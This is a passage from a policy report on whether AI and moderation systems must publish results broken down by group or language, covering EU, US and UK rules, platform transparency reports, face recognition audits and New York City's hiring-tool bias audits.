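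The health chatbot used earlier to compare Rule A and Rule B shows how much falls outside the Act's reporting duties. If it gives only general health information, it is probably not a high-risk system, so nobody has to tell a clinic or a patient how well it works in Yoruba. If it diagnoses illness, it would probably count as a medical device and be subject to the duties that start in August 2028. Even then, Article 13 does not specify whether speakers of a language are a "group of persons". They fit the ordinary meaning of the term, but a provider could argue that language is a feature of the input rather than of the person.

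### Medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale. Its most detailed advice on testing them is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025. The draft recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups of patients, by traits such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, as well as for all patients together. It also contains an example model card and a sample of the summary that accompanies a cleared device. The sample summary includes a model card. The FDA publishes these summaries, so patients and doctors could read the subgroup results if manufacturers followed the sample and put them in the card.

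Manufacturers do not have to follow the FDA's draft guidance, which contains only "nonbinding recommendations". The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, for topics it will work on if resources allow. Manufacturers still have some reason to test by subgroup, since a reviewer can ask for more evidence before clearing a device. But whether that happens depends on the reviewer, so two similar devices could reach the market with very different information about older patients.

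The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers can also change a device after clearance. They can agree on a plan with the FDA for certain future changes, then make them without a new submission if the device stays safe and effective. If the plan's performance requirements cover only overall accuracy, an update could raise it from 90% to 92% while accuracy for a tenth of patients fell from 85% to 75%. A rule on subgroup results would therefore have to apply to updates as well as to the first version.

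Hospitals also use many predictive tools that come with their electronic health records, such as sepsis alerts or scores for a patient's risk of returning. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each of these tools. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, and how well it performs. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, called model cards, to a nutrition label.

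The cards had to include measures of the tool's "fairness", which in practice means some comparison between groups. But the rule let developers choose the measure and did not require a table of results by group. Developers could also mark certain items as unavailable, including fairness measured on data from outside the original source. A hospital could therefore receive a complete card for a sepsis alert and still not know how often the alert missed sepsis in Hispanic women over 80.

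ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, has now removed the model cards altogether, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. ONC kept this cut while scaling back others. It had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but removed only 14 and revised seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

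In its proposal, ONC argued that the criteria it was cutting covered features already well established in the market, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation. The claim that features are well established is weak for results by group, since developers have published few of them voluntarily. The expected saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it does not show what the cards cost. Developers may keep providing the cards if hospitals ask, and large hospitals can require them in their contracts. Small clinics have less bargaining power and fewer staff to test a tool themselves.

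The change also makes it harder for hospitals to carry out a duty from 2024, when the same department told them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The cards showed whether a tool used these traits, so a hospital without a card has to ask the developer or find out for itself.

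### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad law against AI discrimination in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the 2024 law would have required companies to use reasonable care and complete annual impact assessments from 30 June 2026. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the change came about because concern about overregulation led to a bipartisan committee, and the state adopted its recommendations.

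Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. The law sets requirements on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that companies no longer have an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

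The 2024 law did not require a table of results by group either. But its annual assessments would probably have led many companies to compare results across groups, because it is hard to assess the risk of discrimination otherwise. Under the new law, a lender can tell applicants that software influenced a decision without checking whether the software is less accurate for some of them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly addresses catastrophic harm and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a short report that includes the languages the model supports. The law sets no standard for how well a model must work in a language to support it, and it does not require results for each language. A developer could list Yoruba after seeing a few fluent replies. Legislators could turn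 this list into a basic form of disaggregated reporting by requiring an accuracy figure and a harmful response rate for each language.

### Federal proposals and the 2025 order

A bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, comes closer to requiring disaggregated evaluation than any of the US rules above. Supporters have introduced it several times since 2019, most recently in 2025. It would require large companies to assess the automated systems they use for critical decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, credit and health care. In each assessment, they would have to evaluate any "differential performance" associated with race, colour, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status or veteran status.

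The bill's list of traits includes socioeconomic status, which EU anti-discrimination law leaves out, and combinations of traits, which would cover intersectional groups. Companies would also have to explain how they identified people's traits, for instance if they inferred race from postcodes. However, the list omits language, and companies would have to test only for traits they have information on. A company that never records disability would not have to test for it, so the bill would give companies a reason to collect less data.

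Companies would send summaries of their assessments to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which would publish limited information from them. Readers would probably learn that a company had tested its hiring tool, but not necessarily the error rate for each group.

Federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations that create liability for disparate impact. An employer can be liable for disparate impact if a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a substantial disadvantage without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. If a hiring tool rejects 80% of qualified women and 60% of equally qualified men, those two rates would be the starting point for such a case. In December 2025 the Justice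 Department went further and removed disparate-impact provisions from its own rules for organisations that receive its funding.

The order does not forbid companies to test by group, and it cannot repeal the statutes that Congress passed, so employees can still sue under them. The order gives companies less reason to fear that published results will bring a federal investigation, though private lawsuits remain a reason not to publish. It also gives them less reason to run the tests, since federal agencies are less likely to ask for them.

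### The New Delhi commitments

AI companies signed several voluntary pledges in 2026. A September accord with the White House calls on them to set up safety controls and have those controls reviewed internally and independently, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others agreed to ten principles on responsible development, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are more directly relevant to disaggregated reporting because half of their content covers testing across languages.

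India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the commitments on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues count thirteen signatories in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven of them. Seven are international companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket).

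The signatories promised to analyse how people use AI and publish anonymised, combined usage data to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to strengthen "multilingual and use-case evaluations". Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes this as improving testing across under-represented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South, so that models become more reliable outside English-speaking markets.

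Companies promised to publish the usage data, and The Asia Group says the deadline is the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. For languages, they promised only better testing, which they could do without publishing any results. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that companies can choose their own tools and evaluation methods. A company that added one general-knowledge test in Marathi could reasonably say it had kept its promise.

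The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. The OECD describes the framework as a common, voluntary structure in which organisations disclose how they govern AI and manage its risks. The OECD was piloting a new version in March 2026. The framework is better suited to accounts of what a company does than to tables of scores. A company could report that native speakers now review its safety tests in 20 languages without disclosing in which of those languages the model gives the most dangerous answers. The new version could fix this by asking for results in each language the company has tested.

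Reactions were cautious. Nolan quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it a good sign that companies had agreed to anything and hoped that binding international agreements would follow. Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the promise on languages as a "massive step forward" but worried that companies would do only enough to say they had kept it. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically and to tell the communities they consult how much each model has improved. They also want independent tests, because companies that give researchers access currently choose which researchers get it.

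Some work has followed, though not yet the regular reporting that Bhatia and colleagues asked for. Around the summit, Anthropic announced that it would develop locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. In July, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which gives advice on testing, in languages other than English, whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It cites the New Delhi commitments and recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by the method used to provoke the model. It also recommends reporting how much human raters disagreed, and checking model judges separately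 in each language before relying on them.

This advice is more specific than any of the laws in the table, and it comes from the companies' own association. The Forum warns against combining the results into a single score, but Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives one rate for all seven languages in its main safety test. The card does not contradict the Forum's advice, because the test covers a wider range of harms, but the same reasons for separating the languages apply. The Forum proposes common standards for disclosing methods and aggregate results, with sensitive test questions kept private. It does not say that the public should see the results for each language. A regulator could adopt the Forum's list as a reporting template, and the companies would find it hard to argue that their own association's advice was impractical.

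## Europe's rule on accuracy by language for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms and search engines to publish the accuracy of their automated content moderation separately for each language. The rule applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and covers the software that finds and removes posts that break the law or the platform's own rules. The results are public, so readers can see what companies do when a law requires a breakdown by language but defines the measures loosely.

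Article 15(1)(e) requires online services, apart from small ones, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms to break these indicators down "by each official language of the Member States". In practice this means the EU's 24 official languages. The Commission's reporting template leaves out Turkish, which also fits the wording because it is an official language of Cyprus.

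### What Facebook published before the template

At first, platforms chose their own indicators. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, uses the "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated removals that Meta later reversed. Meta counted reversals up to a month after the period ended. It gave a rate for all 24 languages, including these:

| Language | Automated removals later reversed |
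|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Irish | 6.3% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

Meta also gave an overall rate of 4.1%, which is lower than the rate for any single language. This is possible because the overall rate covers Facebook and Instagram together, while the language rates cover only "organic" (unpaid) content on Facebook.

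The table's error rate for Facebook's software is about four times as high in Italian as in Romanian, but this may be only because people appeal more often in Italian. Suppose the software is wrong in 30% of removals in both languages. If Meta reverses 80% of its mistakes in Italian because most people appeal, and 20% in Romanian because few do, the reported error rates will be 24% and 6%.

Overturn rates also vary with the type of content. Across the EU, the posts that Facebook restored after complaints amounted to 7.6% of its removals for nudity and sexual activity, but 1.0% of its removals for spam. These figures include removals by human reviewers, and some of the complaints concerned earlier removals. A language with a lot of spam would therefore tend to have a low overturn rate even if the software handled each type of post equally well in every language.

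The rates are still useful as a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that a platform concedes a mistake each time an appeal succeeds, so there are at least as many wrongful removals as reversals. This minimum holds even if few people appeal, but it is then too low to be informative. The three researchers work for Meta, and their argument is theoretical.

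Some reversals are not admissions of error, for example when a user supplies new evidence. But even if that were true of a third of the Maltese reversals, at least 16% of the automated removals in Maltese would have been wrong. A regulator could reasonably ask Meta to explain that figure, but it could not conclude that the software works better in Slovenian, because the true error rate there might be anything above the minimum. Meta also doesn't give the number of removals in each language, so readers can't tell whether the Maltese rate comes from a hundred decisions or a hundred thousand.

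An overturn rate also doesn't count harmful posts that the software missed. Software that removed only the most blatant hate speech in Maltese would probably have a very low overturn rate, which would make it look accurate.

### The 2024 template

According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules* (2025), inconsistent reports had made it hard to compare services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) therefore set a common template, which platforms have had to use since July 2025. They must publish each half-year's figures within two months, in a machine-readable format, and keep them online for at least five years.

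The template has a row for each language, where platforms enter the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated removals. Accuracy is the share of the software's decisions to remove a post or leave it up that were right. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed. Platforms must report separately for each type of moderation system and explain their choice of indicators.

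The instructions also say how to assign a post to a language. A German video with English subtitles counts as German if the violation is in the speech and as English if it is in the subtitles. If the speech and subtitles are equally in violation, the video counts in both languages. A violation that is only in the images counts in neither.

In a separate text section, the platform is asked to explain how it calculated its figures and, "where possible", how they vary between groups such as "demographic categories or types of products". This comes close to requiring results for groups of people, but a platform can omit them by deciding that they weren't possible to provide. The template also includes the number of moderators with at least upper-intermediate skill in each language, so readers can see whether a language with poor results also has few people to correct them.

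### How eight platforms filled it in

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the new format from eight large social media platforms, covering the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave results for all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave results by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

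LinkedIn fell short of the requirement, but it is unclear how, because Trujillo and colleagues credit it with covering 22 languages in one part of their paper and fault it for reporting by country in another.

Snapchat reported by country instead of language, explaining that it generally doesn't track the language of its content, or can't because of the type of content. Countries are a poor substitute for languages. Nearly all posts from Ireland are in English, so a figure for Ireland is almost useless for judging moderation in Irish. A figure for Belgium mixes Dutch and French, and results for German are spread over several countries. Pinterest has a better excuse, since its content is mostly pictures and the instructions exclude violations that are only in images, but it could still have reported on the text that people post with their pictures.

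Platforms also differ in what they call automated, which affects which decisions their accuracy figures cover. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions. X marked nearly all its decisions there as not automated, although it made them almost instantly.

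These were the first reports under the template. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* records that platforms published a second round in August 2026. Some platforms may have corrected their mistakes since the first round.

### Why accuracy can be near 100%

Most posts break no rules, so software can be right about nearly all posts while missing much of the harmful content. Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. Its software removes 520 of those and wrongly removes 22 harmless ones:

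| | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the rules** | 520 | 480 |
| **Harmless** | 22 | 998,978 |

Precision is 520 / 542, or 96%, and recall is 52%. The software made 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, compared with 99.9% for software that removes nothing.

Facebook reported nearly the same combination, with an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. The precision and recall show that the software rarely removes harmless posts but misses almost half of the harmful ones. A reader who saw only the accuracy would think the software was perfect.

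Accuracy also depends on which posts a platform counts. If the platform in the example left out the 998,978 harmless posts that stayed up, the same software would have an accuracy of 520 / 1,022, or 51%. The published figures make it possible to estimate what each platform counted. For every rule-breaking post, the software misses (1 − recall) posts and wrongly removes recall × (1 − precision) / precision. If all three rates describe the same posts, then:

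share of posts that break the rules = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The last column of this table applies the formula to the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, here rounded to three decimals where the platform gave more:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
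| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 145% |

It is unlikely that 96% of TikTok posts break its rules. TikTok probably calculated its accuracy almost entirely on violating posts, while Facebook included the harmless majority. The difference between 1.00 and 0.918 is therefore not evidence of which platform moderates better.

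Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same posts. With a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, accuracy must be at least about 90%, even if the calculation leaves out every harmless post that stayed up. Snapchat may have used different samples for different measures, or combined results from several systems in a way that made the totals inconsistent.

YouTube's recall of 0.0015 would mean that its software caught fewer than two in every thousand violations, yet YouTube reported near-perfect recall for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues think this contrast makes it unclear what the figures mean. YouTube may have counted as caught only the videos that software removed without human help. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful videos, the software removes two by itself and sends 900 to reviewers, who remove them. Recall is 90.2% if the 900 count as caught and 0.2% if they don't. It is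 unclear from the template which is right.

Recall also takes the most work to measure of the three. Reviewers can estimate precision from a sample of removed posts, but to estimate recall they must also find violations among the posts that stayed up. Measuring a recall near 50% to within five percentage points requires 384 violations. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample needs about 384,000 posts to contain that many, and doing this in 24 languages would take more than nine million posts. Platforms can reduce the number by oversampling suspicious posts, but some languages may have too few violations to measure recall well. The instructions don't require platforms to report the sample size or a confidence interval, so readers can't tell a careful estimate from a rough one.

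### Do the figures reveal anything?

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute, who used to work on trust and safety at Canva, argues that the Act requires platforms to report the wrong numbers. He distinguishes counts of what a platform did, such as removals and appeals, from measures that require someone to judge whether the platform was right, such as precision and recall. In late 2024, for example, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had apparently removed more posts by mistake, but the counts could not show how many.

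Davy thinks the legislators largely copied the counts that companies were already publishing voluntarily. He sees one exception, the duty to report indicators of accuracy, but calls the information it has produced so far "essentially meaningless". He adds that the implementing regulation prescribed a format but "did not touch on metric definitions".

This describes the overturn rates fairly but understates what the template covers. The template requires precision and recall by name, both of which Davy wanted, and also includes how much illegal or rule-breaking content users see. Facebook's recall of 0.52 is unflattering and would be hard to infer from counts of removals and appeals. But Davy is right about definitions, as the implied shares in the table show. The template names the measures but doesn't specify which posts they apply to. It also requires them only for automated removals, so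 human moderators' mistakes go unreported unless a platform chooses to disclose them.

Davy had criticised Meta for withholding the precision figures for all its removals, which it has since begun to publish. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave averages of about 91% and 92% by the end of June 2026. These worldwide averages do not show differences between languages, such as Meta's reversal of nearly a quarter of Facebook's automated removals in Italian and Maltese in the first half of 2025.

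Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the Act doesn't require a platform to set a target in advance, so outsiders have no standard to compare its results with. A platform could report a recall of 20% in Maltese every six months and still meet its reporting duty. If it had declared beforehand that at most 3% of its removals would be wrong, a reversal rate of 4.7% would show that it had missed the target, unless more than a third of the reversals were made for reasons other than error.

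### Enforcement

The Commission can fine very large platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, but it does not appear to have penalised any of them for failing to report accuracy by language. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, the advertisement archive and researchers' access to data. Platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit, but those audits did not prevent the gaps in the first reports.

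Trujillo and colleagues distinguish failures that the Commission could fix by enforcing the existing rules from those that need new guidance. Enforcement could fix reports that omit languages or use country codes instead of language codes, and the paper recommends software that checks every report before publication. Such a check could also reject impossible combinations like Snapchat's. It could not determine what TikTok or YouTube meant by accuracy and recall, so the Commission would have to specify which posts go into each calculation and whether a post counts as caught when software finds it and a person removes it.

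## What published audits of face recognition and hiring tools changed

Publishing results by group has probably helped improve some face analysis products, but New York City's rule on hiring tools has produced few results that an applicant could find or use. The difference seems to come from how the tests are run and published. Outside testers run face recognition systems on the same photographs and publish the results together. In New York, each employer hires an auditor, supplies its own data or its vendor's, and posts the results on its own website.

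### The follow-up to Gender Shades

In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated *Gender Shades*, the 2017 test of programs that guess gender from a photograph. Their follow-up, which came out in 2019, covered the three companies that the first audit had named and two that it had not, Amazon and Kairos. They used the same portraits and obtained these error rates:

| Company | In the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
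|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Their overall error rates had also fallen, by about 6 to 8 points, so the companies had not improved results for one group by making them worse for the others.

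Publicity is a plausible cause of these improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and the largest gains were for the group with the worst results in the audit. The researchers sent the companies their findings in December 2017, two months before naming them in public. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the findings, and Microsoft and Face++ followed about four months after IBM.

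The comparison with Amazon and Kairos doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvements, because nobody had run this test on their products in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 55% then, Amazon would have improved by 24 points without being in the first audit, more than IBM did. Kairos was also a poor comparison because its chief executive had responded publicly to that audit. And although the researchers had not shared their photographs, a company could have used the information in their paper to rebuild the set and tune its product to it.

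Reported error rates can depend heavily on who does the testing. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident.

Companies may also fix only what an audit measures. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had smaller gaps between groups in guessing gender, which outsiders had publicly audited, than in other face analysis tasks. A regulator that tests the same task every year should therefore expect the gap to shrink first, and perhaps only, on that task.

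The audit had effects beyond the products. Campaigners and members of Congress cited it in letters about police use of face recognition. In June 2020, after mass protests over racial equality, IBM left the market and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police, though it is hard to say how much the audit contributed. One unwelcome effect was that IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

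### NIST's tests by sex, age and country of birth

Face recognition in the strict sense means deciding whose face is in a photograph, which Gender Shades did not test. NIST tests two forms of it. One-to-one matching checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate, and one-to-many matching searches a database for the person in a photograph. In both, the software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and counts the pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. It can make a false match between two different people or miss a match between two photographs of the same person.

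For its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), NIST ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, according to NIST's announcement. Only the police photographs had labels for race. For the rest, NIST used country of birth and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth may be a reasonable substitute for race.

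A score of 0.8 from one developer's software means something different from 0.8 from another's. According to the civil liberties site Privacy SOS, NIST therefore set each algorithm's threshold to produce the same false match rate for white men, for example one in 10,000, and then measured the other groups at that threshold. In one-to-one matching, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. With a baseline of one in 10,000, that would be one in 1,000 to one in 100.

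*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, points out that NIST found "undetectable" differences in false matches between demographic groups for six suppliers of one-to-many software. This is good evidence that a developer can avoid such differences, but it doesn't show which software a particular police force or airport has bought.

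Missed matches and false matches tend to have different causes. NIST's current results page, *FRTE Demographics*, attributes missed matches largely to poor photographs. Bad lighting may leave dark skin underexposed, and a fixed camera may catch very tall or short people at an angle. Better cameras and lighting would help with both problems. False matches vary between groups even in excellent photographs, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from certain groups. The developer may have trained the algorithm on too few faces from those groups, which a better camera would not fix.

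NIST now sorts people into 50 groups by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth. To measure false matches, it compares portraits of different people in the same group. This is a harder test than comparing people from different groups, since almost any algorithm can tell a young Polish man from an elderly Kenyan woman. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then publishes the lowest and highest rates for any group, the ratio between them and several other measures of inequality. For missed matches, it publishes the best and worst results by region of birth, using medium-quality airport photographs.

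NIST last updated the table in March 2025. It lists each algorithm by name, with the date its developer submitted it, so a buyer can compare two products on the same groups and photographs. NIST also gives the overall missed match rate, which lets readers look first at the more accurate algorithms.

The figures for one-to-one matching can understate the problem in a database search. If a search consists of N separate comparisons with strangers, each with a false match rate f, the probability of at least one false match is:

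1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With 1,000 similar faces in the database and a false match rate of three in 100,000, about 3% of searches for someone not in the database would return a stranger. For a group with ten times that rate, about 26% would. NIST warns that some search software doesn't work as a series of one-to-one comparisons and needs separate tests.

### British police and the match threshold

Police across the UK use Cognitec software to search about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which reports test results for this software by demographic group.

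The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies and the police cadets. The volunteers had stated their own ethnicity and gender. The laboratory searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs that had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The database included the volunteer in 3,513 searches and left them out in 3,914. The software ranked the right photograph first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

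That result says little about false matches, since software without a threshold always returns somebody. The laboratory therefore repeated the analysis at five thresholds. In this table, a false match is a search that returned someone although the volunteer was not in the database:

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
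| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The threshold changes the gap between groups as much as the choice of software might. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 widens the gap between Black and white women from about 10 percentage points to 57, but reduces the ratio from about 100 to 5. A limit on the ratio alone would again favour the worse option, in this case 0.70, because at that threshold most searches for Black women who aren't in the database return a stranger.

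The ratio of 100 is also very imprecise. The 82 white women account for roughly 800 searches, so a rate of 0.1% probably means one false match. The rate for Black women is better established, at 9.9% with a standard error of 2.6 points, and the difference between the two rates is far too large to be due to chance.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but created a racial gap in missed matches. The software then found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. A missed match may keep the police from identifying a suspect, whereas a false match may lead them to investigate someone in the database who merely resembles the suspect.

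The mix of people the police search for also affects who appears in the results. The laboratory estimated the results at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests between 2020 and 2022. Black women made up 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of the false candidates. The test database held equal numbers from each group, which the real database is unlikely to do, so the true shares will probably differ.

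The police knew about the bias long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered forces to use a higher threshold for matches. They reversed the order the next month, after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were surely useful, but in the laboratory's test the software found 92% of the people who were in the database even at the strictest threshold. Either many of the lost leads were false, or security camera images are so much worse than the test photographs that correct matches also score poorly.

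The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use, but the Home Office's summary states that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the threshold the police use. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold must be about 0.80 or lower, where the false match rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The summary mentions only "a limited set of circumstances" in which some groups are more likely to appear wrongly in the results. Readers needed the full table to check that description.

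Publication brought scrutiny from outside the police. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not known about the bias, and called this disappointing. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the software. It also stressed that trained staff check every potential match. These checks reduce the risk to innocent people, but the test did not cover them.

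The Home Office had already bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, so publication cannot have prompted the purchase. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors for any group when the threshold was between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale. At a much higher threshold, it found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women. The error-free result is impressive, but only about 590 of the searches with no correct match in the database were for Black women. Even if those searches were independent, finding no false matches among them would be compatible with a false match rate of up to 0.5%, and the real database is about a hundred times larger than the one tested.

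One of the laboratory's criteria for an equitable system is that differences between groups are not statistically significant. This criterion is easier to meet when the test is small. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's software made false matches for 1.2% of Black women and no white women, and the laboratory judged the variation between groups too small to be significant.

A public test also covers only one version of a product. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says the later versions are much less biased. The public may therefore learn little about the software their police force runs from a good result for the company's latest algorithm in NIST's table.

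### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of the automated tools they use to hire or promote people. The law covers software that uses machine learning to produce a score, ranking or similar output, but only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions.

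The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For each group, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool puts through to the next stage, and then the impact ratio, as set out in AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job:

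| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 160 | 72 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 125 | 45 | 36% | 0.72 |
| Native American women | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.40 |

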